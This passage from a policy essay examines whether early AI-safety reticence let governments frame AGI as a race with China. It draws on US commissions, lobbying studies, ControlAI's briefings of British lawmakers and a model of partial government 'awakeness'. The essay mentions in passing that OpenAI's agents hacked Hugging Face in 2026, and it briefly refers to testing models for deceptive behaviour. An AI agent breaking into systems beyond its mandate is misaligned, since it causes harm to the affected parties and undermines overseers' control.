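Neither account describes OpenAI presenting the plan to a government, so it can't have been any government's first impression of AGI. It is still one of the better pieces of evidence for the critics. In 2017 several well-informed people had worked out why describing AGI to states as a prize was dangerous, and had put the argument in slides and emails. They won the argument, but only inside a private company. Meanwhile Altman was telling officials about a Chinese Manhattan Project, and no one in these accounts made the opposite case to those officials.

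### What the White House had already written

The American government had already considered AGI before any of Altman's meetings. In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which discussed whether machines might one day become more intelligent than people and escape human control. The report accepted what it described as the consensus among experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

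A companion document, the research plan from the task force that Matheny co-chaired, included a passage on long-term safety that raised the possibility of AI systems repeatedly improving their own software and called for research on keeping such systems safe. The White House had also held a public workshop on AI safety and control with Carnegie Mellon University that summer. Neither autumn document presented AGI as something to build before China did.

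The earliest official American account of AGI treated it as a safety problem, if a remote one. The critics could fairly reply that a few paragraphs hardly set a frame, particularly from an administration with three months left in office, whereas Altman went in person and asked for billions. But the account does change their complaint, because it shows that the White House had heard about the danger and decided it could wait. That was a reasonable reading of what most experts thought in 2016.

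### Two commissions and a speech

After 2016, official attention went mostly to AI in general. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at CSET analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. A growing number of the articles described AI as a competition, but they made up a declining share of everything written about AI. In *Talking AI into Being* (2021), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and hugely disruptive, partly by appealing to international competition.

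Competition was therefore a familiar way to talk about AI by 2020, though not the only one, and none of that talk depended on AGI.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, made competition its main theme. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, who later said that nobody in government could get AI right. Its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair, but found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It called for annual federal spending on non-military AI research to reach $32 billion by 2026.

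The report said very little about AGI. Its chapter on how to test AI systems and decide when to trust them mainly concerned systems that the armed forces and spy agencies were likely to buy. It also recommended that the United States affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and ask China and Russia to do the same. So even this report, the fullest statement of the competition view, allowed for agreements with the competitor.

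Matheny was one of the 15 commissioners. Nobody outside the commission knows how hard he pressed the others about AGI, or whether he thought it was worth raising. But he had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and he helped write Washington's most thorough account of AI as a contest with China, so it is hard to argue that the document took the form it did because safety people were excluded. The critics would have to say that safety people took part but held back, which would fit what Jimenez said about advisers in Washington.

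AGI became an official goal only in November 2024. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advises Congress on the national-security side of trade with China, put a race to AGI at the top of its yearly recommendations. It wanted Congress to pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win that race. The recommendation included multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the industry's supplies, but didn't mention safety.

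Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the report gave no real evidence that the Chinese government was doing this. Intelligence officials had found the same weakness in Altman's claim seven years earlier, but a congressional commission backed this one.

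This may be largely because Congress set up the commission to look for dangers from China, so it was likely to see AGI as one of them. Other parts of the government still thought about AGI differently. Three days before the report came out, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Schmidt's commission had recommended.

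Vice President JD Vance rejected the safety frame altogether at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and warned Europeans against strict regulation. He did not discuss AGI. He also warned against partnerships with "authoritarian regimes" that export subsidised technology, an apparent reference to China, which he did not name.

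| Document | AGI | China | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | A short discussion, which put it decades away | Not a reason to build AGI | Long-term dangers acknowledged and postponed |
| Schmidt's commission, March 2021 | Very little | The main reason to act | A chapter on testing, mostly for national-security systems |
| US–China commission's first recommendation, November 2024 | The goal | The rival to beat | Nothing |
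| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Nothing | Implied, not named | Mentioned in order to reject it |

The timing doesn't fit the critics' argument well. Schmidt's commission wanted to beat China at AI but hardly mentioned AGI. No commission made a race to AGI its top recommendation until two years after ChatGPT's release. By then the safety community had been publicly warning about extinction for a year and a half, and Britain had held a summit on the subject that China attended. The commissioners in 2024 could easily have heard the safety argument as well as the views of the companies and the hawks, and they still recommended a race.

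### How companies influence what officials think about

The critics are on firmer ground when they blame the companies for part of this. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would bring about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They most often mentioned these channels of influence:

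- Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. A company does this when it affects which problems officials think about and how they understand them.
- Advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13.
- Academic capture came up in ten. Companies can influence researchers by funding them, for example, and officials then rely on the research.
- Information management came up in nine. A company knows more about its models than anyone else and can choose what to reveal.
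- Cultural capture through status came up in seven. Officials may defer to people whom they admire or who seem brilliant.
- Media capture, in which companies influence the press and so what officials read, also came up in seven.

Agenda-setting produces the first frame, so it matters that nearly all the experts named it. The study also suggests that a ministry with one frontier AI researcher is an easy target because its officials have to get most of their information from the companies. But the study counted how many experts mentioned each channel, which doesn't measure how much influence the companies had, and nobody interviewed the same officials before and after a lobbyist's visit.

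OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 is a good example of what the experts described. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reported that in March the company cited competition with China as a reason to exempt it from copyright rules and state AI laws. In May Altman testified at a Senate hearing about winning the AI race. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AGI could be "almost unimaginably bright", but only if America took steps to ensure that an American-led version of AI prevailed.

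Two years earlier, in May 2023, Altman had told the Senate almost the opposite. He warned that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license powerful models. Marantz said that Altman often went to Biden's White House, urged officials to regulate more heavily, and even told them that the executive order didn't go far enough. OpenAI's rhetoric changed when Trump returned to office.

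Most members of Congress first paid attention to AGI in 2023, when they heard about it from Altman, the head of an AI company, who told them it was dangerous. This confirms the critics' suspicion that companies reached lawmakers first, but not their account of what the companies said. Altman may also have been following the frame as much as setting it, since he argued for regulation while the president favoured it and for competition once the president preferred that.

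Amodei's position is harder to explain this way. In an essay of October 2024, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should get a clear lead in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and denying adversaries the chips they need. NonZero Newsletter argues that both men play "the China card" when they lobby, but that Amodei's hawkishness seems to come more from conviction. If so, Amodei, who was among the people most worried about an arms race in 2017, had come to believe that democracies should win one.

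Politicians have also used the idea of regulatory capture against AI safety. In Paris, Vance said that when a big incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should wonder whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question, and Wei and colleagues would presumably agree that someone should ask it. But this suspicion means that a company's warning about AGI can make some officials less inclined to believe in the danger. An earlier warning from scientists with no AI company to promote might have been most useful here, although Vance's government might have ignored it too.

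### Danger as a reason to hurry

The idea of a race came partly from the safety community's own books, not only from companies and generals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. He meant this as a warning, but it also implied that it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first, since that project may get to decide everyone's future.

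Altman drew that conclusion almost immediately. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. A month later he asked governments to regulate it, ideally in a way that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He said this openly two years before the intelligence officials heard about China, while most of the safety community was still avoiding governments.

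Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the most influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024. He was an insider who believed in the danger. He had recently left OpenAI, where he had worked on the team responsible for keeping future superhuman systems under control, and before that he had worked for FTX's charitable fund. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, and that it could then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would soon follow. Superintelligence would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. He thought the American labs were so poorly secured that China could steal their work, so the government would have to step in and run something like a Manhattan Project.

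Safety was important to this argument. Aschenbrenner thought that nobody yet knew how to control superintelligence and that the most dangerous period would be very short. A country a year ahead of its rival could use some months of that lead to work on safety, but one only weeks ahead couldn't stop to fix a problem without risking its lead. On that view, a warning about AGI is also a reason to go faster now.

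The argument depends on whether the leading country would use its lead this way. A government that has spent years telling itself it must not lose may find reasons to keep going, even with a comfortable lead. The lead may also disappear, because a country that announces a Manhattan Project gives its rival a strong reason to start one. Campos had predicted in 2022 that officials who heard about AGI's dangers would conclude that they had better build a safe one before China built a bad one, and here a former safety researcher was recommending that they do so.

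People in Washington noticed the essay. Ivanka Trump recommended it online that September, and two months later the US–China commission called for its Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years but that Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) had already covered a similar argument from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who is dismissive of AI safety. Andreessen argued that if AGI was like the atomic bomb, then American labs were highly vulnerable to Chinese spies.

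Other safety researchers had publicly argued against this way of thinking. In 2018, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a conference paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned that talk of a race could do harm whether or not a race was happening, because it could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and make cooperation between countries look naive. The field therefore had a rebuttal six years before it was most needed, but very few people whose job was to take it to a commission's staff.

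That is the strongest remaining argument that the silence did harm, but an earlier campaign would have spread both messages. Officials who asked safety people in 2017 why AGI was so dangerous would have heard that it could make its owner unbeatable. Some would have remembered that claim instead of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice.

### A rivalry that didn't need AGI

American officials also had many reasons to compete with China that were unrelated to AGI. In 2014 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command and later vice-chair of Schmidt's commission, was promoting a strategy that used autonomous systems to help keep the armed forces ahead of China and Russia. China announced its own ambitions for AI in the 2017 plan. In October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI. The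 officials behind those controls were worried about China's weapons, surveillance and supercomputers, and a briefing on misaligned AGI wouldn't have removed any of those worries.

In 2025, the evidence suggested that China's government was not racing to AGI. American technologists and politicians had described the two countries as locked in an escalating race to AGI since the release of ChatGPT. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls that story powerful but misleading. The Chinese government's main AI policy that year, the "AI+" plan of August, focused on getting existing AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents, more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but none for reaching AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) also argued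 that there was little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence.

There was evidence on the other side. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that AGI is its goal, and the head of Alibaba called AGI his company's primary objective in February 2025. A CSET study of Chinese scientific papers concluded in 2023 that the country's public claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong* AI and for precautions against its risks. The word can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so translators can render the same sentence as referring to AGI or to general-purpose tools such as chatbots.

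The two bodies of evidence fit together if Chinese researchers and companies wanted AGI while their government mostly wanted AI that would raise productivity. Altman in 2017 and Helberg in 2024 described something different. This reading also makes the race look largely like an American idea in those years, although a plan for factories doesn't rule out a secret military programme.

Some experts told Congress this in 2024, and others could have. But the experts needed to know more about Chinese industrial policy than about alignment, and very few people in the safety community of 2016 knew much about China or Congress.

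### A frame that moved

The first frame has weakened considerably in 2026, which suggests it is less durable than the critics fear. On 28 July, in the month that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That would be hard without China, so the signatories were asking the government to treat its rival as a partner in at least one respect.

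In early September 2026, Altman told Axios that AI companies would from now on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He repeated the point later that month in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that safety, not business pressure, had to determine how fast his company moved. Altman has now gone from talking about danger to talking about competition and back. Farrow describes him as someone who tells people what they want to hear, so it is unwise to infer much about his beliefs, but the latest change suggests he thought people wanted to hear about safety.

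The president's position is less clear. Trump met Xi that month, and Axios reported that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Trump also signed the voluntary accord with American companies. In November he and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, and Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

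Twenty-one months earlier, the same administration's vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety. The change probably had more to do with what AI systems had done since then than with any briefing. But it is also evidence that officials can get past a bad first impression. They had heard about a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017, extinction in 2023 and the need to win in 2025, and they could still negotiate with China in 2026.

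The negotiations support only limited conclusions. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. By contrast, the White House's written account in 2024 recorded Biden and Xi's narrower promise about nuclear weapons, three days before the commission proposed its race.

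## What governments did when they were told

Critics of the silence have to guess what officials would have done if somebody had warned them earlier. We can partly check that guess, because a few people did warn governments about AGI before ChatGPT, and campaigners have briefed dozens of legislators since.

### Warnings before ChatGPT

In October 2016, the Obama White House decided that superintelligence could wait, but Obama's advisers recommended that a government committee watch for milestones that might mean general AI was getting closer, and keep senior officials informed. Obama expressed much the same view to *Wired* that month, saying he had asked his national-security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world, and joking that somebody should stay close to the power cord.

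Waiting for a signal was sensible as long as someone was watching for it. But Donald Trump took office three months later, and his science office had no director for almost two years. In March 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI replacing American workers was "not even on our radar screen" and put it 50 to 100 years away. A few outsiders who kept asking about the milestones might have helped, without having to persuade anyone that AGI was near.

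In July 2017 Elon Musk gave the bluntest warning of the period, telling a meeting of US state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and urging them to regulate it before something went badly wrong. John Hickenlooper of Colorado said afterwards that the room had gone silent. But Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he still didn't understand what kind of regulation Musk wanted, beyond telling people to slow down. Musk suggested governments begin by learning more about AI. No state passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI until California enacted SB 53, eight years later.

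In 2017, Musk got about as good an audience as safety researchers could have hoped for. He failed to persuade Ducey because nobody knew what to ask for, a problem Flynn described that same year.

Some legislators went further than the governors. That December, Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney introduced a bill to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The bill included a definition of artificial general intelligence, but it died in committee. In August 2018 California's legislature unanimously endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles from a conference the Future of Life Institute had held the year before. They call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and for strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. The legislature had therefore officially supported guarding against existential risk from AI more than four years before ChatGPT.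 The resolution had no legal force, and Scott Wiener did not introduce SB 1047 until more than five years later.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee on AI reported in April 2018, after collecting more than 200 written submissions. It said little about AGI, complained that popular culture gave people a misleading picture of AI, and thought blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. But it wanted an ethical code, and asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework. Britain hosted a global summit on AI in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

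The attempt that got furthest hardly mentioned AI. In June 2022 Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, a Republican, proposed that the government assess global catastrophic risks, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies. Their bill's definition of existential risk referred to human extinction. Congress passed a version of the bill that December as part of the yearly defence act, and RAND produced the assessment in 2024, with AI among its subjects. The bill is the nearest thing to a test of whether legislators would put their names to the word "extinction" before ChatGPT, and it showed that they would, at least when AI was one of several risks.

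None of these warnings was part of a long campaign, and Musk's was a single appearance. Still, they show that officials generally didn't treat the subject as mad, but listened and then commissioned a study, passed a resolution or took no further action.

### "Crickets"

An official in 2021 didn't need a private briefing to learn that people were trying to build AGI. In December of that year, Ozzie Gooen pointed out in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* that several technology companies were openly saying so. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, and Musk and Bill Gates had both talked about the danger in public. Gooen thought a company that announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal would draw attention, but with AGI he heard only "crickets". He assumed governments took the companies' claims for overconfident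 marketing.

This is evidence against the view that the safety community's silence kept governments ignorant, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a minister can easily be unaware of a bestselling book.

Most of the people who replied to Gooen had other explanations. Haydn Belfield, who would argue with Campos a year later, said governments were about as interested in AI as in clean technology or satellites. He thought transformative AI was several decades away and said governments plan badly over such long periods. He expected them to pay more attention as it got closer, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. His timeline now looks much too long, but governments have paid more attention, as he predicted. David Manheim thought governments have trouble responding to anything more than a few years away, and even then respond only if it is effectively certain. If they had reliable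 data that aliens would arrive in ten years, he expected them to fight about it and commission studies. Another commenter, thinking of an interview with Obama, thought reasonable officials see the case for worrying about AGI but can't put it ahead of the issues that decide the next election.

If these commenters were right, an advocate in 2016 or 2021 had to convince officials that AGI might be close, when most of the experts those officials could consult would have said it wasn't. A data scientist told Gooen that nobody they had met outside effective altruism seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. The data scientist called GPT-3 cool language software, but didn't think it meant a world takeover was coming any time soon. An official who checked an advocate's claims with someone like that would have been reassured.

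Manheim also warned Gooen against reading too much into the lack of a public response. The Defense Department can't be seen to interfere in domestic business, he said, and the FBI and the National Security Agency can only enforce laws that already exist. Intelligence officials looked into Altman's story about a Chinese AGI project, for example, but Gooen couldn't have seen that.

When another reader asked what it would look like if the American government did mind, Gooen listed several signs: politicians talking about AGI in public, security officials meeting the companies and the people worried about them, early legislation, agency reports on possible scenarios, and government jobs for people who understood AGI. Some of these already existed in a small way. Cantwell and Delaney had defined AGI in a bill, the British government had mentioned non-aligned AGI in its strategy three months earlier,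 and Jason Matheny was working in the White House. Gooen was right that they didn't amount to much. But they suggest that some officials had heard of AGI and given it a low priority, and it isn't clear that one more briefing would have changed that.

### A hundred and twelve signatures

ControlAI has produced the best evidence that briefings achieve something. In February 2026 it reported that in little more than a year it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, and that 112 had supported its campaign. It reportedly had about three full-time staff doing this work. If all the supporters came from the briefings, as many as three in four of the lawmakers briefed signed on. Gabriel Alfour cited the result as proof that the experts who had warned him against raising the subject were wrong.

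A critic replied that the number sounded more impressive than it was. By the critic's count, only 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic picked five of the MPs at random and looked up what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence and the need for global cooperation, though he didn't seem to treat AI as one of his main causes. The other four had either said nothing that the critic could find or had talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or the effect of data centres on the climate. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harm chatbots can do to mental health, so there may be a few dozen MPs who will sign most things that are critical of AI.

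The wording of ControlAI's statement also made it easy to support. Signatories noted that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company bosses want the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise security. They called on the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so Labour MPs who signed were asking for something they had already stood for election on. The bill to introduce the regulation was still stalled in the summer of 2026.

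Alfour answered that he hadn't been writing an impact report, only showing that the experts' prediction had failed, since lawmakers had listened and signed. He added that the Lords had held two debates in January, one that began from extinction risks and one from a possible moratorium on superintelligence. The critic wasn't very impressed, since the Lords debate several subjects every working day and have little power.

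Alfour is right about the prediction. Even if people in Westminster laughed at his staff after they left the room, many of them still signed. But another reader drew a distinction that matters more for what an earlier campaign could have done. A lawmaker can sign a vague statement after hearing some new information, but has to accept the argument behind a law before voting to stop companies from making a great deal of money. ControlAI's figures so far measure only signatures, not votes. We also don't know how many lawmakers turned down a briefing, so it's hard to say whether ten times the staff would get 350 MPs to sign or only a few more than 35.

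### Forty members of Congress

The critic and Alfour were arguing partly about what counts as success, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the summer of 2026, has a scale that helps. It sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: aware that serious people think there is a big problem.
- Level 1: convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: actively pushing for safety.
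- Level 3: pushing for it even at some cost to themselves, or alone.

The essay counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, and puts them at Level 0 or 1 on that evidence. It finds roughly three members at Level 3. Most of ControlAI's signatories would also be at Level 0 or 1 on this scale, and Lake might have reached Level 2 on the day of his speech.

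The count was only "a handful" in early 2023, which doesn't fit the essay's claim that it doubles roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, five members in early 2023 would have grown past the 535 seats in Congress before the summer of 2026. Going from five to 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 13 months, so the faster rate can only apply to a shorter period. The slower growth is still respectable. A member can also talk about AGI because they want America to build it first, so the 40 aren't all allies of the safety community.

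The essay's gloomiest estimate is that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The writer runs CeSIA, a think tank that exists partly to have these conversations, and tells readers to discount the essay accordingly. The estimate comes largely from personal experience. At least a third of the policymakers the writer had met in international forums weren't even at Level 0. The writer concedes that some officials had the conversation and dismissed it. An outsider can't easily tell these officials from those who never had it.

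Some harder evidence suggests that governments still hear little about AGI. CeSIA's staff searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in 15 each, and "takeover" in one. A keyword search will miss submissions that described the same danger in other words, but it would have to miss a great many to change the conclusion. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They meant it to open a conversation with officials, who they worried would stop reading at the first risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own submission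 and named the risks.

Access is uneven too. Senior people at the European Commission held 97 meetings about AI in 2023. Companies and their lobbyists had 84 of them, civil society had 12 and academics had one. Google alone had ten.

All this makes it harder to blame the missing conversations on the early restraint. By the summer of 2026 the safety community had been free to talk about extinction for more than three years, and according to CeSIA most of the people who matter still hadn't heard about it properly. Self-censorship explains some of that. But the essay also estimates that only about 500 people worldwide work on the non-technical side of AI safety, and that perhaps a fifth of them spend their time meeting officials. There were far fewer in 2016. Even if everyone in the field had decided to speak plainly that year, there would have been too few of them to meet most ministers.

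### What happens when you tell the public

Officials also respond to voters, so an earlier campaign might have worked by alarming the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a randomised trial in which it measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. In a funding request on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, the lab had said it would show different groups different harms and compare both what people said they would do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

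Extinction scored lowest on the index, at 14 out of 100. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. Because the top score was exactly 100, the index probably ranks the harms relative to each other. The share of people who would act on extinction therefore can't be read from its score of 14. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is a lot for a survey.

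In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about extinction did worst, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Two of the team work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public interested in AI risks, so they have a professional interest in which message works. But they would presumably have been happy to find that the most serious risk was also the most persuasive.

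Neither result means that the public is indifferent to warnings about extinction. In three experiments with 10,800 people, reported by Neuroscience News, headlines about AI as a catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which had worried them much more to begin with. Worry and willingness to act don't always go together. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes Social Change Lab research in which AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern, and infers that warfare is the most likely cause of protest. But environmental harm ranked highest in the trial, which measured willingness to act.

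The trial in effect asked people filling in a survey to give up some of their evening for a cause, but listening to a briefing and deciding what to do about it is part of a legislator's job. Legislators can also ask questions and check the answers with an expert. Officials already plan for disasters that nobody has experienced, such as a full nuclear war, so an unfamiliar danger may put them off less. They may still underestimate exponential growth, since Trippenbach and colleagues cite evidence that even highly educated people do.

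They also cite research that when the public doesn't care much about an issue, elites and institutions decide the policy. That is bad for safety advocates in 2026, because the AI companies have plenty of lobbyists. It would have been better for them in 2017, when companies had much less money at stake in frontier models and a few persistent people might have been almost the only ones raising the subject with officials. A poor showing with the public is therefore weak evidence that a quiet campaign among officials would have failed.

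Still, the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement behaved much like the public in these experiments. They agreed that extinction was worth worrying about but then, as far as the critic could tell, mostly turned their attention back to deepfakes and data centres.

### Would it have worked in 2016 or 2020?

Three people could have toured Westminster in 2016 as easily as in 2025, but they would have had less to show. The document Alfour shares most often is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading AI companies signed in May 2023. A campaigner in 2016 had an open letter from the previous year, signed by Musk and Stephen Hawking among others, but it asked for research to make AI beneficial and warned only of "potential pitfalls". ControlAI can ask MPs to hold the government to its promise of regulation, which no British government had made by 2016. Lake's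 speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and in 2016 there were no models worth testing this way. MPs in 2025 had also probably used a chatbot themselves.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the best argument for starting early anyway. Alfour thinks persuasion is the easiest step, but CeSIA's head thinks a single meeting achieves almost nothing. The essay cites a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, which are among the most effective persuasion methods researchers have found. They moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 of a standard deviation. If officials change their minds when they hear the same thing repeatedly from several independent people, a field that began talking to them in 2016 would have been repeating its message for six years when ChatGPT came out.

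Much of that repetition would have gone to people who then left office. Britain had five prime ministers between the start of 2016 and the end of 2022, and more than half of the MPs elected in 2024 had never sat in the Commons. Peers and senior civil servants stay longer, so an early campaign would have done better to focus on them.

Early warnings can also lose credibility if nothing happens for years. Even in 2023, some people who took the risk seriously worried that the alarm had come too soon, and that politicians who had backed it would look silly if nothing terrible happened for a decade. AI has moved fast enough since then that this hasn't been much of a problem. It would have been a bigger problem for a minister who took up AGI in 2016 and could point only to a program that played Go. Campaigners could have limited the damage by admitting that nobody knew when AGI would come, but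 that would also have made it easier for the minister to delay acting.

ControlAI's achievements in 2025 make one fear behind the restraint look exaggerated. Legislators will listen to strangers who tell them that AI might kill everyone, and California's vote suggests that this was already true in 2018. But neither the vote nor the signatures produced a law. An earlier campaign would most likely have led to more of the resolutions, committees and official studies that people were already getting without one. It might also have had an answer ready for Governor Ducey, which would have been more useful than another warning.

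Campaigners had a better chance of persuading governments in 2020 than in 2016. They could demonstrate GPT-3, and governments had just seen in the pandemic how much harm ignoring an unlikely disaster can do. The British government included AGI in its strategy in 2021, and Peters and Portman proposed their bill in 2022. This timing fits Habryka's lower figure of at least one wasted year much better than eight.

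## Whether silence delayed a race between states

People kept quiet about AGI's strategic power because they wanted more time. If their silence delayed a race between states, that benefit may outweigh the missing staff, the late draft laws and the lost chance of Republican support. It is hard to tell whether it did, because a delayed race looks the same from outside as one that nobody was about to start.

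### Why the silence might have worked

In the late 2010s AI was cheap by a government's standards. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $5 million to $12 million. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon requested roughly $800 million for AI in 2021, enough for dozens of such runs. Companies were reluctant to bet that much on one model before they knew it would make money, but a government that believed in AGI in 2018 wouldn't have needed a profit. With a few billion dollars, it might have had something like GPT-4 well before 2023. It would have struggled to hire the engineers, but it could have paid a company to do the work, as Altman was suggesting in 2017.

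Someone who kept quiet in 2017 could also still speak in 2018, but a briefing to a defence ministry could not be taken back. So people who couldn't tell whether officials would race other states to build AI or regulate it had a good reason to wait. But waiting helps only if you learn something in the meantime, and hardly anyone was testing how officials would react, so by 2022 the community knew little more about this than it had in 2017.

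Officials might also hear only half of the message, as Campos feared. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, an essay written after ChatGPT's release, predicts that intelligence services will hear points about capabilities "ten times louder than danger-related points". Its author had seen an advocacy group's web page about AI that could hack nearly everything, and worried that it would encourage somebody to pay for such an AI. The group changed the page after the author complained. The essay still tells advocates to explain extinction properly rather than stay silent, since it considers politicians grown-ups who can follow the argument. The author later wrote that the essay no longer fully represented their views.

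### The valley of doom

In 2025, Gideon Futerman proposed a model in which a government that half understands AGI is more dangerous than one that has barely noticed it or one that understands it fully. He called this dangerous middle stage the "AGI Awakeness valley of doom". By "awake" he roughly meant that officials know superintelligence is possible, make it a priority, see that it could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and regard something about it as a threat to their survival.

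- A barely aware government thinks of AI as a matter of jobs, deepfakes and children's safety. It doesn't see a security emergency, so ordinary complaints can add up to regulation that slows the companies down. Some concern about extinction can help too, and Futerman thinks that is how Britain came to set up its AI Security Institute.
- A half-aware government has grasped that AGI could make its owner dominant. It sees China as the threat and getting there first as the way out. Arguments about national survival then override worries about jobs or safety.
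- A fully aware government believes that the AI itself may kill everyone, whoever builds it. It has good reason to restrain its own companies and seek a treaty.

In the valley, AI slows down only if officials decide that racing itself harms national security, for example because a rival would attack rather than lose. Futerman made that argument in an earlier paper but considers it fragile, because an official who thinks American data centres are safe from attack can reject it.

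The model implies that a warning that leaves a government only half aware may do more harm than one that officials ignore. Whether to give the warning depends on how likely it is to make the government fully aware, and on how safe the world is if the government stays barely aware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% under a barely aware government, 30% under a half-aware one and 10% under a fully aware one. If a warning is sure to make a barely aware government either half aware or fully aware, it is worth giving only if the chance of full awareness is above 50%. If the risk under a barely aware government is 28% instead, that chance only has to be above 10%.

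A few dozen people giving occasional briefings in 2017 probably wouldn't have convinced any government of the dangers of AGI, which supports the decision to stay quiet. But they probably wouldn't have persuaded one to race for it either. The Obama White House had heard the argument and thought general AI was decades away, so it was far from seeing AGI as something to race for.

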